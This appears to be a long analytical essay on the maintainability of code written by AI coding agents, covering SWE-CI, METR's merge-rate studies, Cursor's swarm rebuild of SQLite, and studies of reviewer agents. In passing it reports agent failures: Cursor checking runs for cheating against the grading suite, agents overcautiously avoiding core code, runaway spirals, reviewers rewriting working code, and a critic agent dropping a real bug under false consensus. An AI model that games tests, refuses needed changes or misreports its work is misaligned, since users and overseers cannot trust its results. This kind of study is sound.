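*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from code that people wrote. The researchers are from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Each of the 100 tasks uses two versions of a real project, on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. The agents' goal is to develop the older version until it passes the newer one's tests. An architect agent studies the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, a programmer agent implements them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

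After round i, the code receives a score aᵢ. A score of 1 means that it passes as many tests as the newer version does, 0 means no progress, and −1 means that the agents have broken every test that originally passed. The overall score, EvoScore, is a weighted average:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ / Σ γⁱ

A γ above 1 gives later rounds more weight. Suppose one team scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 over three rounds, while another scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. With γ = 1, both average 0.5. With γ = 2, the team that declined gets 0.37 and the one that improved gets 0.63.

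Only two of the 20 models tested, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half the tasks without breaking a test that had previously passed. Most models did so in less than a quarter of tasks. Newer models always did better than older ones from the same company, and the largest gains came from models released in 2026. Giving later rounds more weight lowered the rankings of the GPT, MiniMax and DeepSeek models and raised those of Kimi, GLM and Qwen.

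On the tasks they solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human code on a style checker, but all 20 scored worse on the maintainability index, which accounts for complexity. Chen and colleagues also found that the agents changed fewer lines than people did, and they interpret the extra human lines as an investment in structure. Some of those lines may have improved the structure, but the people were developing a whole project for months and must have written code that no test required.

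*SWE-CI* can't show much about large architectural choices, because people made those before the agents began. Orlanski and colleagues criticise such benchmarks for that reason. They also cite *SWE-Milestone* (2026), which chains agents' code across 98 milestones. Pass rates in that benchmark fell from 80% to 38%.

Falling scores don't prove that the agents' earlier code caused the drop, because later tasks may be harder. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by keeping the later task the same. The researchers took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks, emptied some of the functions in each project and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed all the tests that the human version passed. The same model then attempted the benchmark's original task twice, once on the human code and once on its own.

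All four models attempted 406 of these tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax 2.5 each solved 25 fewer when they built on agent code, and GLM 4.7 solved 39 fewer. GPT-5 solved the same number either way. GLM had the largest drop on any one benchmark, at 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was 8.2 points on restructuring tasks and 4.1 points on bug fixes.

Complexity and other conventional measures mostly did not explain which tasks went wrong. Differences in how the code checked inputs and handled errors predicted failure better, but these are closer to untested behaviour than to architecture. The agents also rewrote only a few functions inside a structure that people had designed, so they had little opportunity to make architectural errors, and the experiment probably understates the harm such errors do.

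### Whether maintainers would merge the code

Experienced programmers can judge a program's structure by reading the code. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared agents' test results with such judgements. In its *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests, including four that had passed, and found that none could be merged without more work.

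All four passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. Two had other quality problems, such as code that was brittle or hard to read, and one didn't work properly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need at least 15 minutes to repair one of them, and 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original jobs took.

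For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without knowing who had written them. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged, so METR adjusted the models' results for their strictness. Even after that adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24 points below their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests.

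The maintainers attributed each rejection to one main reason, which was poor code quality, damage to other code, or failure to solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models. METR warns that the agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study is also about a year old.

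These are good reasons not to equate a test score with usable code, but they aren't strong evidence about architecture. The human repairs in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, which leaves little room for an architectural error. "Code quality" also included style and project conventions.

Cognition has since built a benchmark around the same question. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it has 150 tasks and grades each repair with hidden tests and a maintainer's criteria. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. That should make the grading more realistic, but Cognition sells a coding agent, and each task is still a single issue.

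Rejections in real projects are harder to interpret. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study that labelled rejected agent pull requests by hand and found that most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed.

### What happens after the merge

Projects might undo or rewrite agents' code more often if it were much harder to work with. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for 90 days each. Projects reverted 11.5% of those from humans, 6.1% of those from Codex and 14.5% of those from Devin. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were between 10.5% and 12.5%, statistically indistinguishable from the human rate.

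So agents did not do worse as a group, and the choice of agent mattered more than whether an agent or a person wrote the code. But people choose which tasks to give each agent, and Codex may have received easier ones. The human pull requests also came from 810 projects that used agents, while most of the agent pull requests came from other projects.

That mismatch can reverse a result. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests for files that describe servers and networks. Across all projects, pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement had a merge rate 8.5 points higher than human ones, but when the comparison was made within the same projects, their rate was 4 points lower.

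Kraishan also counted follow-up commits to each pull request's most-changed file and divided them by the number of lines changed in the pull request. Claude Code had the lowest median rate, 0.5 per 100 lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its median pull request changed 495 lines, while the human median was 52. At those sizes, a single follow-up commit would give Claude Code a rate of 0.2 and a person a rate of 1.9. Much of Claude Code's apparent advantage could therefore come from size alone.

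Other researchers have measured how long agents' lines last before someone changes them, with conflicting results. Popescu and colleagues found that human lines outlasted those of every agent they studied. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how long the code lasted, but more bug fixes in the agents' code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much these results depend on method by running 88 versions of the analysis on 854,139 lines from 215 projects.

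Lines written by agents that a person supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to go unchanged for longer than human-written lines, and the choice of method almost never reversed this. The results for Devin depended much more on the method. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's lines were changed sooner than human-written ones. But one commit can change hundreds of lines at once, so those lines aren't independent evidence. When the analyses grouped lines by project to account for this, only 3 of the 22 found a difference, no more than with randomly shuffled labels. Comparisons within the same project found no difference.

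None of this rules out architectural errors, because long-lived code can be a good or a bad sign. In the shop, the forgotten copy of the discount rule survives longest because nobody updated it.

### Whether agents can simply rewrite bad code

In 2025, METR thought it somewhat unlikely that human standards of code quality matter less for AI agents than for people, because those standards seem useful whenever a project grows. It raised the possibility because agents type faster, cost less and have more memorised knowledge than people, and a module's structure may not matter much if an agent can rewrite the module in minutes.

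Some evidence supports the objection. Orlanski and colleagues tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. With GPT 5.5, it cut erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints with all tests passed fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Evidently, cleaner code didn't help the agent enough within a few checkpoints to make up for the effort of keeping it clean. Cursor also reports that its agents managed a major redesign of the browser when told to.

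Agents seem less likely to start a redesign unasked. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents had two hours for each checkpoint and no limit on cost, so they could have rewritten their programs. But the average number of highly complex functions rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. The programs' growth would explain part of that increase, but not why the agents didn't split up the functions.

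The experiment by Patel and colleagues is even stronger evidence against the objection, because it began with a rewrite. The agents reproduced existing functions well enough to pass every existing test, but three of the four models then did worse when they built on the rewritten code. In one of METR's examples, the agent's version of a function that splits text first checks the type of each input and stops with an error if one is wrong, while the human version doesn't check. If another part of a program relied on the function accepting such inputs and no test covered this, replacing the human version with the agent's would break that part.

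Rewriting is reasonable for a small program with a complete specification or a trusted older version to compare it with. Running GPT 5.5 on *SlopCodeBench* cost an average of about $1.50 per checkpoint. Carlini's compiler cost nearly $20,000 and still had faults that its tests missed. In a swarm, rewriting a shared module can also disrupt every agent using it.

Rewriting also doesn't help with a fault that nobody has noticed. An agent could replace the shop's three copies of the discount rule with one in a few minutes, but first it would have to find the third copy and know that all three should agree. Until then, the shop would lose $5 on every returned $100 order.

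## Two swarms building the same database

Duplicated rules like the shop's discount can multiply quickly in a swarm. Cursor tried to prevent this in a redesigned swarm, and in July 2026 it published a comparison with the old one. Lin writes that both swarms had to build SQLite in Rust. The new swarm's database answered more queries correctly in the same time, but the swarms' code differed much more than their final scores.

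### The task and the grade

The agents received SQLite's 835-page manual and instructions to implement all of it. Cursor withheld SQLite's source code, its tests, the finished program and internet access. Unlike the six agents in the smaller database project, these swarms couldn't compare their answers with the real SQLite's.

Cursor graded the results with sqllogictest, the public collection of queries that had exposed the gaps in the six agents' database. SQLite's developers built it to check that different database programs give the same answers. It contains millions of queries, and a swarm's grade was the fraction its database answered correctly. The agents didn't know the suite existed. After each run, people at Cursor also looked for cheating and checked that the agents had built the whole database, not just the parts the suite covers.

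Each swarm did the job with four combinations of models. In two of them, a single model (GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.5) was both planner and worker. In the other two, the planner was Anthropic's Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, and the workers ran on Composer 2.5, a cheaper model made by Cursor. In each comparison, the old and new swarms had the same models and the same amount of time, so better models can't explain the new swarm's lead.

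### Planners that contradict each other

Lin considers split-brain design the old swarm's biggest coordination failure. Suppose a root planner assigns filtering rows to one subplanner and sorting them to another. Both tasks need a rule for comparing a number with text. If each subplanner has its workers write one, the database has two rules that may give different results. If the rules are in separate files, no merge conflict reveals the problem.

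Cursor addressed this through prompts that now tell planners to make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and to ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. In the example, the root planner would settle the comparison rule before creating the subplanners, but it would have to anticipate that filtering and sorting both need one.

Two planners that are both aware of a design question can also answer it differently, and each keeps changing the same files back to suit its own design. Lin calls this contention. Better merging can't help, because the two designs need the files to do different things. The new swarm's agents therefore record decisions in shared design documents, and any code that depends on a decision includes a compiler-checked reference to the document. If planners unknowingly record contradictory decisions, an agent called a reconciler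 merges the documents, and the swarm uses the references to update the dependent code to match.

Lin doesn't explain how the compiler checks a reference, but each decision could have a name that the code has to mention. If the reconciler replaced the decision "text before numbers" with "numbers before text", the old name would disappear and the sorting code would stop compiling. An agent would then have to look up the new decision. The compiler could confirm that the decision exists but not that the code follows it, so an agent could update the name and leave the sorting unchanged.

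### Crowded files and untouchable code

To resolve a merge conflict, a worker has to stop and learn what the other agent was trying to do. Lin found that workers usually overwrote the other agent's change or abandoned their own. A neutral agent with no task of its own now resolves conflicts.

Conflicts are especially common in what Lin calls megafiles, popular files that grow because many agents each add a few lines and none is responsible for keeping them small. As these files grow, they become slow to copy, compare and merge. Workers in the new swarm can flag a bloated file, and the system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller modules.

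Agents can also be too cautious. Lin thinks they have learned from working on people's codebases not to touch core code, even when it needs to change. He calls the result ossification. For example, if the function that reads a row from the database returns every value as text, a cautious worker that needs numbers to add up a column will convert the text in its own module instead of changing the function. The next worker with the same problem will do the same.

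Cursor's solution is to let agents make changes that break other agents' code. A worker that thinks a core change is worthwhile may make a small patch outside its own task and leave a comment explaining why. Every module that still expects text then fails to compile, and the agent working on each one finds the comment and updates its own part. In Cursor's browser swarm, one mistyped name could send many agents off to make the same repair, so it's important that they can learn from the comment what has changed.

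This depends heavily on the compiler. Rust's compiler rejects a program that treats a number as text, but many other languages would report the problem only when the code ran, if at all. Even in Rust, a change in meaning can go unnoticed. If the function started numbering rows from one instead of zero, the program would still compile.

Cursor also replaced git, whose locks Lin considers too coarse for hundreds of agents, with its own version control system. All changes pass through this system, so collisions show up there first, and Cursor built several of the remedies into it. Lin says the new system peaks at around 1,000 commits a second, compared with 1,000 an hour for the browser swarm. That peak is a poor guide to the database runs, since by his other numbers the new swarm running Grok 4.5 made only about 1,000 commits in its first two hours.

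### A guide written by the agents

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change during a run, so one agent's discovery is lost to the next unless something records it. In earlier runs, Cursor had told agents to keep notes and document their decisions. The new swarm adds the Field Guide, a folder whose contents the agents alone decide. Their only restriction is a limit on the number of lines. The harness gives every new agent the guide's index.

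Lin thinks the guide should record surprises, because the model has already learned the rest. SQLite, for example, normally lets a user store a word in a column meant for whole numbers. A worker that found this in the manual might add a line about it so that later workers didn't "correct" it. The line limit forces agents to choose what to keep.

Lin compares this to stigmergy, the way ants and termites coordinate by changing their surroundings instead of communicating directly. Ants will also follow a trail that leads nowhere, and a wrong entry in the index would similarly reach every agent that started after it was added. Lin calls the early results promising but gives no measurement of the guide's effect.

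### What the two swarms produced

The new swarm outscored the old one with every combination of models. At the four-hour cutoff, its scores ranged from 73% to 85%, while the old swarm's ranged from 11% to 77%. All four new runs later passed the full suite. Lin warns against reading too much into a score at any one moment, because the agents in each run chose their own approach. In some runs they laid groundwork for the whole database first, so the score stayed low for hours and then jumped. In others they concentrated on one area, and the score rose early and then levelled off.

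The most detailed figures come from the two Grok 4.5 runs. Cursor paused the old swarm just before the two-hour mark because it was out of control.

| | Old swarm, about two hours | New swarm, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Packages | 54 | 9 |

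The old swarm's most contested file accounted for about a tenth of all its conflicts, and 1,173 different agents had changed it. The old swarm also produced 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, an example of split-brain design. The new swarm settled on nine packages early and never added another.

The old swarm had slightly more than one conflict per commit. If the new one kept up its pace for four hours, it made about 1,900 commits, or at least two for every conflict. So conflicts per commit fell by at least half, but commits per hour fell about seventyfold, which means most of the drop in conflicts came with the drop in commits. This supports Lin's view that the old swarm's commits were mostly busywork, with agents undoing and redoing each other's changes.

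The old swarm did much better with some other models. With Fable 5 as the planner and Composer 2.5 as the worker, both swarms eventually passed the full suite. The old one needed 64,305 lines of what Lin calls engine code, and the new one needed 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the old swarm scored 97% with 19,013 lines, and the new one scored 100% with 4,645.

The final scores give no reason to prefer either of the Fable databases, though one has six and a half times as much engine code as the other. The larger one probably contains a lot of duplication, but the direct evidence of duplication, the three SQL packages, comes from the old Grok run, which never got near a full score. *Cursor Agent Swarms*, an independent summary of the experiment, puts the Fable line counts in the same table as the Grok conflicts, as if one pair of runs had produced both.

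The line counts are also hard to interpret because Lin doesn't define "engine code". SQLite had about 155,800 lines of C in 2023, excluding blank lines and comments. Even allowing for the difference between languages, 4,645 lines seems far too few to implement everything in the manual. Lin may be counting only the core that runs queries, or the agents may have left out much of what the suite doesn't test, although Cursor's own review was supposed to catch such omissions.

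### Strong planners and cheap workers

The cheapest of the four combinations cost about an eighth as much as the most expensive. Lin gives the lowest and highest costs, and The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* takes the others from Cursor's chart.

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
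| Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Fable 5 | Fable 5 | $20,057 |

The runs that used only Opus or only Fable were extras, which Cursor graded informally. Lin calls them solo runs, but he also calls the code from one of them the swarm's output, so they were probably swarms whose agents all used the same model.

Workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run and more than 90% in most. Planner tokens cost more, so in the cheapest run the Opus planners cost about $928, more than two-thirds of the total, while the Composer workers cost $411. When GPT-5.5 did both jobs, the planners cost about $1,190 and the workers $9,373. Workers accounted for almost all of the difference in cost between the two runs.

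Lin concludes that only a few steps in a large job, such as dividing up the work and making the main design decisions, need the best available model. Once the planner has turned these decisions into explicit instructions, a cheaper model can follow them.

Price explains only part of the saving. The Decoder attributes the gap between $9,373 and $411 almost entirely to Composer's lower price, but it also reports that the GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens and the Opus and Composer run used 2.6 billion. If workers used about 90% of the tokens in both runs, the Composer workers used between a sixth and a fifth as many tokens as the GPT-5.5 workers, at about a quarter of the price per token. The difference in token use may be because Opus gave clearer instructions, GPT-5.5 uses more tokens on any task, or one of the runs was unusual.

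The two runs with Composer workers also show that the planner with the highest price per token isn't always the best value. Fable 5 costs about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, but it used so few tokens that its planning bill was slightly smaller. Its workers then used several times as many tokens as Opus's workers, and by subtraction they must have cost at least $1,300. They may have used more tokens because a short plan left them more to work out.

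Cursor found that a capable, inexpensive model could do most of this job. The Decoder places Composer 2.5, the worker model, level with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, so the experiment doesn't show that weak workers are good enough. It also can't show that the planner has to be a strong model, because Cursor never tried a cheap one.

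### What the comparison cannot separate

Cursor used the same models in both swarms, so this comparison is better evidence about organisation than the browser project, where Cursor changed the models and the design together. But the new swarm differed from the old one in at least eight ways. It had design documents, a merge agent, a way to split large files, licensed breakage, the Field Guide, a new version control system, a varied set of reviewers and new rules for planners. Lin suspects the reviewers were a major reason the quality held up. He may be right, but Cursor didn't publish any runs with one of these features removed.

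Such a test would be affordable. Cursor could keep the version control system and remove each of the other seven features in turn, which makes eight versions including the complete swarm. Running each version three times with Opus 4.8 and Composer 2.5 would cost about $32,000 if every run cost as much as the original. That is roughly the cost of one and a half of Cursor's runs that used only Fable 5.

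Repeated runs would help too, because Cursor seems to have run each version only once per combination of models. If the old and new swarms were equally good, the new one would still win all four comparisons by chance one time in sixteen. Geng and Neubig's results also varied widely between runs of the same system. The difference in conflicts between the Grok runs is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation, but the scores in some of the other pairs might differ only by chance.

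The new swarm also failed with one model. Cursor had wanted to use GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5.5 but dropped it after runaway spirals worse than any the other models had produced. Lin thinks Sol is more sensitive to literal and emphasised wording, and says there wasn't time to adjust the prompts. His explanation is plausible, and tuning the prompts for one model would have been unfair to the others. Still, the new swarm won in every combination Cursor graded, and those exclude the failed attempt with Sol. Good organisation evidently depends on prompts that suit the model, so a team that moves to a newer model may have to tune them again.

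Cursor has a commercial interest in the results. It makes Composer, so the finding that cheap workers are good enough favours its product. *Cursor Agent Swarms* raises this objection but takes the finding seriously because other practitioners had reached the same conclusion independently. Lin also calls Grok 4.5 "our" model. According to The Decoder, Elon Musk's SpaceX had recently bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion. Three of the four combinations therefore used models that Cursor or its owner sells.

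### An unusually well-described program

*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026), an analysis on the site yage.ai, argues that the job suited a swarm unusually well. The manual set a fixed, detailed goal, Rust's compiler gave immediate feedback on every change, and a program could grade the answers automatically. In most product work, much of the difficulty is deciding what to build, and that decision changes as people use the software, so a swarm given a vague goal would just build the wrong thing faster.

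Few projects could write such a manual in advance. An anonymous reader commenting on OpenNET's *Клон SQLite на Rust, воссозданный AI на основе спецификаций* (2026) points out that SQLite's developers wrote the manual while building and maintaining the program, and corrected it as they found mistakes. The 835 pages therefore describe software that has existed since 2000. The Decoder's example of a production job on this scale is also a rewrite. Sixty-four copies of an early version of Fable 5 did most of the work of moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from Zig to Rust, writing over a million lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

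Other readers on OpenNET objected that the models must have seen SQLite's source code in training, so withholding it meant little. Nobody has shown how much the models remembered, but SQLite's code is public and widely copied. The full scores are therefore weaker evidence that a swarm can build a database from a description. Prior exposure to the code doesn't explain the new swarm's lead, because the old swarm's models had the same training.

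### What outsiders can inspect

Lin invites readers to examine minisqlite, the code from the run that used only Opus 4.8. He says it looks great at first glance, but Cursor hasn't analysed it more deeply. Because the code comes from one of the informally graded runs, inspecting it can't settle how the two swarms' designs compare.

*Cursor Rewrites SQLite* reports that minisqlite has about 200,000 lines of Rust, 14 packages and 5,650 tests. It has no command-line program and no C-language interface, which most programs use to access SQLite. It also lacks prepared statements, which let a program send a query once and run it repeatedly with different values. The most serious omission may be file locking between programs. SQLite lets several programs share one database file, but minisqlite coordinates access only within a single program, so two programs writing to the same file could corrupt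 it. The analysis isn't wholly reliable, because it wrongly attributes the old swarm's 70,000 conflicts to the browser project, but anyone can check these omissions in the public code.

A perfect score on sqllogictest doesn't rule out any of them. The suite checks the rows a query returns. *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* notes that it doesn't cover the C interface, locks between programs, heavy simultaneous use or recovery after a crash. SQLite's own developers use four independent sets of testing tools and have about 590 times as much test code as program code.

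Cursor also published no speed measurements for any of the databases. Vagabond Research's *Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* shows why that matters, using a different Rust version of SQLite that one developer had built with a language model. It had 576,000 lines of code, passed all its own tests and could read and write SQLite's files. But in Vagabond Research's test, looking up rows by ID in a 100-row table took 1,815 milliseconds, about 20,000 times as long as the 0.09 milliseconds SQLite took. Cursor would probably have noticed a slowdown that extreme while running millions of queries, but it could easily have missed a tenfold one.

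## When a reviewer agent improves the code

Cursor's database experiment couldn't isolate what its reviewers contributed. Smaller experiments have measured a reviewer's effect directly and found that some reviewers make the code worse. In one, a reviewer cut the share of correct programs from 91.4% to 82.8%, mostly by rewriting code that already worked.

### What a reviewer sees and what it may do

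A reviewer can only find faults that show up in what it looks at. For example, a shop might raise its discount from 10% to 15% in the checkout and the invoices but forget the refund module. Most reviewers start from the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds and removes. Here the diff would contain two correct edits and nothing about refunds.

| What the reviewer looks at | How it could find the forgotten refund rule | What it may still miss |
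|---|---|---|
| The diff | Only by searching beyond it | Anything outside the changed lines |
| The diff and the specification | The specification says refunds must match payments | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| The coder's transcript | The coder searched for only one form of the rule | Mistakes the coder explained convincingly |
| The whole codebase | Comparing the three modules | What the user wanted |
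| The running program | Placing an order and returning it | Faults that don't yet affect behaviour |

Reviewers also differ in their permissions. Some only comment and leave the decision to the coder, while others can block a merge until someone deals with the problem. A third kind edits the code directly, which breaks the single-writer rule. If the reviewer is wrong, a comment wastes the coder's time and a block delays the merge, but a rewrite can put a bug into working code.

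Finally, the reviewer may run on the same model as the coder or on a different one. Cursor varied both the model and what the reviewer could see. Some reviewers read a worker's full transcript, some read only its output, and some saw only the codebase. Lin reports that no kind of reviewer caught everything, but that different kinds caught problems the others missed. He gives no separate figures for any kind.

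### What a clean context gains and loses

According to Yan, Cognition's Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that Devin writes, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missing edge cases and security holes. Cognition sells both agents, and Yan doesn't explain who decided which findings were real bugs, how many were false alarms, or how many bugs remained.

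Devin Review worked best with a clean context. Yan attributes this partly to avoiding the context rot of the coder's long session. The reviewer also has to work out what the code does by reading it, without being swayed by the coder's explanation. If the user asked for an insecure design and the coder complied, a reviewer that never saw the request is more likely to object.

A reviewer with a clean context doesn't know the reason for each choice. Suppose the shop's owner told the coder to exclude gift cards from the discount. The reviewer sees an odd exception and reports a bug. To deal with this, Cognition has Devin check the reviewer's findings against the user's instructions and its own earlier decisions before acting on them. Yan says models can now judge this reasonably well with some dedicated prompting.

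But this lets the coder decide which findings about its own work to accept. A coder that misunderstood the user's request may reject a correct finding for the same reason. A reviewer without the specification also can't tell that a feature is missing. It might be better to show the reviewer the request but not the coder's reasoning, which would keep the context short and still let the reviewer check the code against the request. Yan publishes no comparison of the two approaches.

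### When rewriting helps

Whether a rewriting reviewer helps depends on the coder as well as the reviewer. Let p be the share of the coder's programs that are correct. The reviewer repairs a share r of the wrong programs and breaks a share b of the correct ones. After the review, p(1 − b) of all programs are still correct and (1 − p)r have become correct:

accuracy after review = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r = p + (1 − p)r − pb

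Review therefore raises accuracy only if (1 − p)r is greater than pb, which is the same as

r/b > p/(1 − p)

A better coder leaves fewer programs to repair and more to break. If a reviewer repairs half of the wrong programs, this is the largest share of correct programs it can break without lowering accuracy:

| Coder's accuracy | Largest tolerable share broken |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% |
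| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

A reviewer that improved the code of last year's coder can therefore make the code of this year's coder worse, even if the reviewer itself is just as good. The formula also applies to reviewers that only comment, but then r and b depend on the coder as well as the reviewer. The coder lowers b when it rejects false alarms and lowers r when it rejects correct findings.

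### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both shares in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems with hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, each wrote a draft for every problem, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft, couldn't run any code, and had to return a complete program, which could be the unchanged draft.

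| Coder | Reviewer | Repaired | Broken | Correct at the end | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | – | – | 83 (71.6%) | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 (89.7%) | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 (84.5%) | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Claude | None | – | – | 106 (91.4%) | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 (91.4%) | $0.39 | 136 s |
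| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 (82.8%) | $0.38 | 118 s |

When Claude reviewed Codex's code, it fixed 26 of the 33 wrong solutions (r = 0.79) and broke 5 of the 83 correct ones (b = 0.06). Accuracy rose from 0.716 to 0.716 + 0.284 × 0.79 − 0.716 × 0.06, or about 0.897. When Codex reviewed Claude's code, it fixed 30% of the wrong solutions and broke 12% of the correct ones, so accuracy fell from 0.914 to 0.914 + 0.086 × 0.30 − 0.914 × 0.12, or about 0.83.

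Both reviewers repaired three of Claude's ten failures, so they differed only in how many correct programs they broke. Part of the harm Codex did came from Claude's high starting accuracy. Even if Codex had repaired and broken Claude's drafts at the same rates as its own, Claude's accuracy would have fallen to about 90%. The rest of the harm came because Codex broke a larger share of Claude's correct drafts than of its own, and repaired a smaller share of the wrong ones.

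Claude's drafts took more than twice as long, and Xiang and colleagues think this is because Claude checks its work more thoroughly before finishing, which leaves a reviewer little to find. They also read some of the changes and got the impression that Codex tends to start over when unsure. In one problem, Claude's draft kept a moving window of numbers in a sorted list to find their median, and it passed. Codex replaced the list with a different data structure, and the new program failed. They say Claude usually repairs one fault and keeps the rest, but they didn't count rewrites, and their own table lists their example of such a repair as Codex reviewing itself.

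Some repairs also had little to do with reviewing. In one of the 26, Claude only removed formatting marks around the program so that the grader could read it, which a few lines of ordinary code in the harness could have done.

In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026), Xiang advises always having a more capable model do the review. Olausson and colleagues, whom his paper cites, had earlier found the largest gains when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's code. But the reviewer doesn't always need to be more capable, since Codex improved its own drafts by 13 points.

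Having Claude review Codex's code cost about $1.40 for each net additional correct program, and having Codex review its own code cost about 95 cents. Replacing Codex with Claude as the coder, with no review, gained 23 correct programs for about 18 cents each. No pair of coder and reviewer did better than Claude alone, which suggests that a team free to use either model should have changed the coder before adding a reviewer.

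These results may not carry over to ordinary projects. The problems were short and self-contained, with no existing code to break and no conventions to follow. Suzhen Zhong, who researches code review by agents at Queen's University in Canada, told LeadDev something similar about benchmarks in general. The 30% repair rate also comes from only ten failed Claude drafts, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The harm from Codex's reviews was barely statistically significant. A reviewer that could run tests would probably break less, because the harness could reject any rewrite that failed a test the draft had passed. Xiang and colleagues also suggest having the reviewer decide whether to intervene before it writes anything.

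### Shared blind spots

A second reviewer helps only if it notices faults that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 40% of faults and their misses are independent, both will miss the same fault in 16% of cases. If they always miss the same faults, that figure stays at 40%. Cursor uses varied reviewers for this reason.

Qiu and Gill (2026) found in *Adversarial Review* that using copies of one model to review code can add very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone solved 77% of 105 LiveCodeBench tasks. It solved the same share when it criticised and revised its own code, and when a separate copy reviewed the code. With two separate reviewers, it solved 75%. Qiu and Gill say self-criticism didn't help because the critic and the coder made the same mistakes.

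Yan is less worried about this. He argues that two agents running on the same model aren't biased in the way a person checking their own work is, because an agent's behaviour depends on its context and it has no ego to protect. The experiments so far don't fully support either view, since Codex gained from reviewing its own drafts but Opus and Sonnet did not.

The obvious remedy is to have a different model review the code. A study by Song, which Xu and Chen (2026) cite in *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, tested two kinds of reviewer on planted errors. One used a different model, and the other used the same model with a fresh context. They found partly different errors, which is a reason to use both. Giving the reviewer different information can also help. Two models that read the same diff will both miss the shop's refund module, but any reviewer that tries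 to return an order could find the fault.

### A critic for the reviewer

Another way to improve a review is to have a second agent check it. In Qiu and Gill's design, a reviewer examines the code and a critic then challenges the review. The two can exchange up to five rounds of text, and the coder changes the code only after they agree. If they agree immediately that the code has no faults, the work is finished.

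With this design, Sonnet 4.5 solved 87% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. Another design, with three independent reviewers and a fourth agent that combined their opinions, solved 82% according to the paper's table, but 85% according to its text.

The same design did worse than a single reviewer at writing useful review comments. Qiu and Gill tested both on 100 real pull requests and had a model compare the agents' comments with those of human reviewers. They measured the results with F1, which combines the share of the agents' comments that match a human one with the share of human comments that the agents found. The single reviewer scored 0.495, compared with 0.457 for the reviewer with a critic.

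Qiu and Gill call the cause false consensus. In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic raised a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic withdrew its objection, and the bug was left out of the review. In another case, the reviewer listed one real bug and some vague concerns, and the critic agreed with all of them and added another vague concern.

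They responded by requiring evidence. A critic that disagrees must either cite code that contradicts the reviewer or mark its objection as unsupported by code. If the objection is unsupported, the reviewer must cite code that confirms the suspected bug or drop it. The score rose to 0.533, the best of the designs they tried. But they wrote the new rules after studying failures on the same pull requests, so the result needs repeating on fresh ones. F1 also penalises an agent for finding a real bug that the human reviewers missed.

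On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, the design solved 75.2%, compared with 71.6% for Claude Code alone. It solved 18 more problems but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Qiu and Gill didn't give the lone agent as many tokens, so the extra tokens may account for some of the gain.

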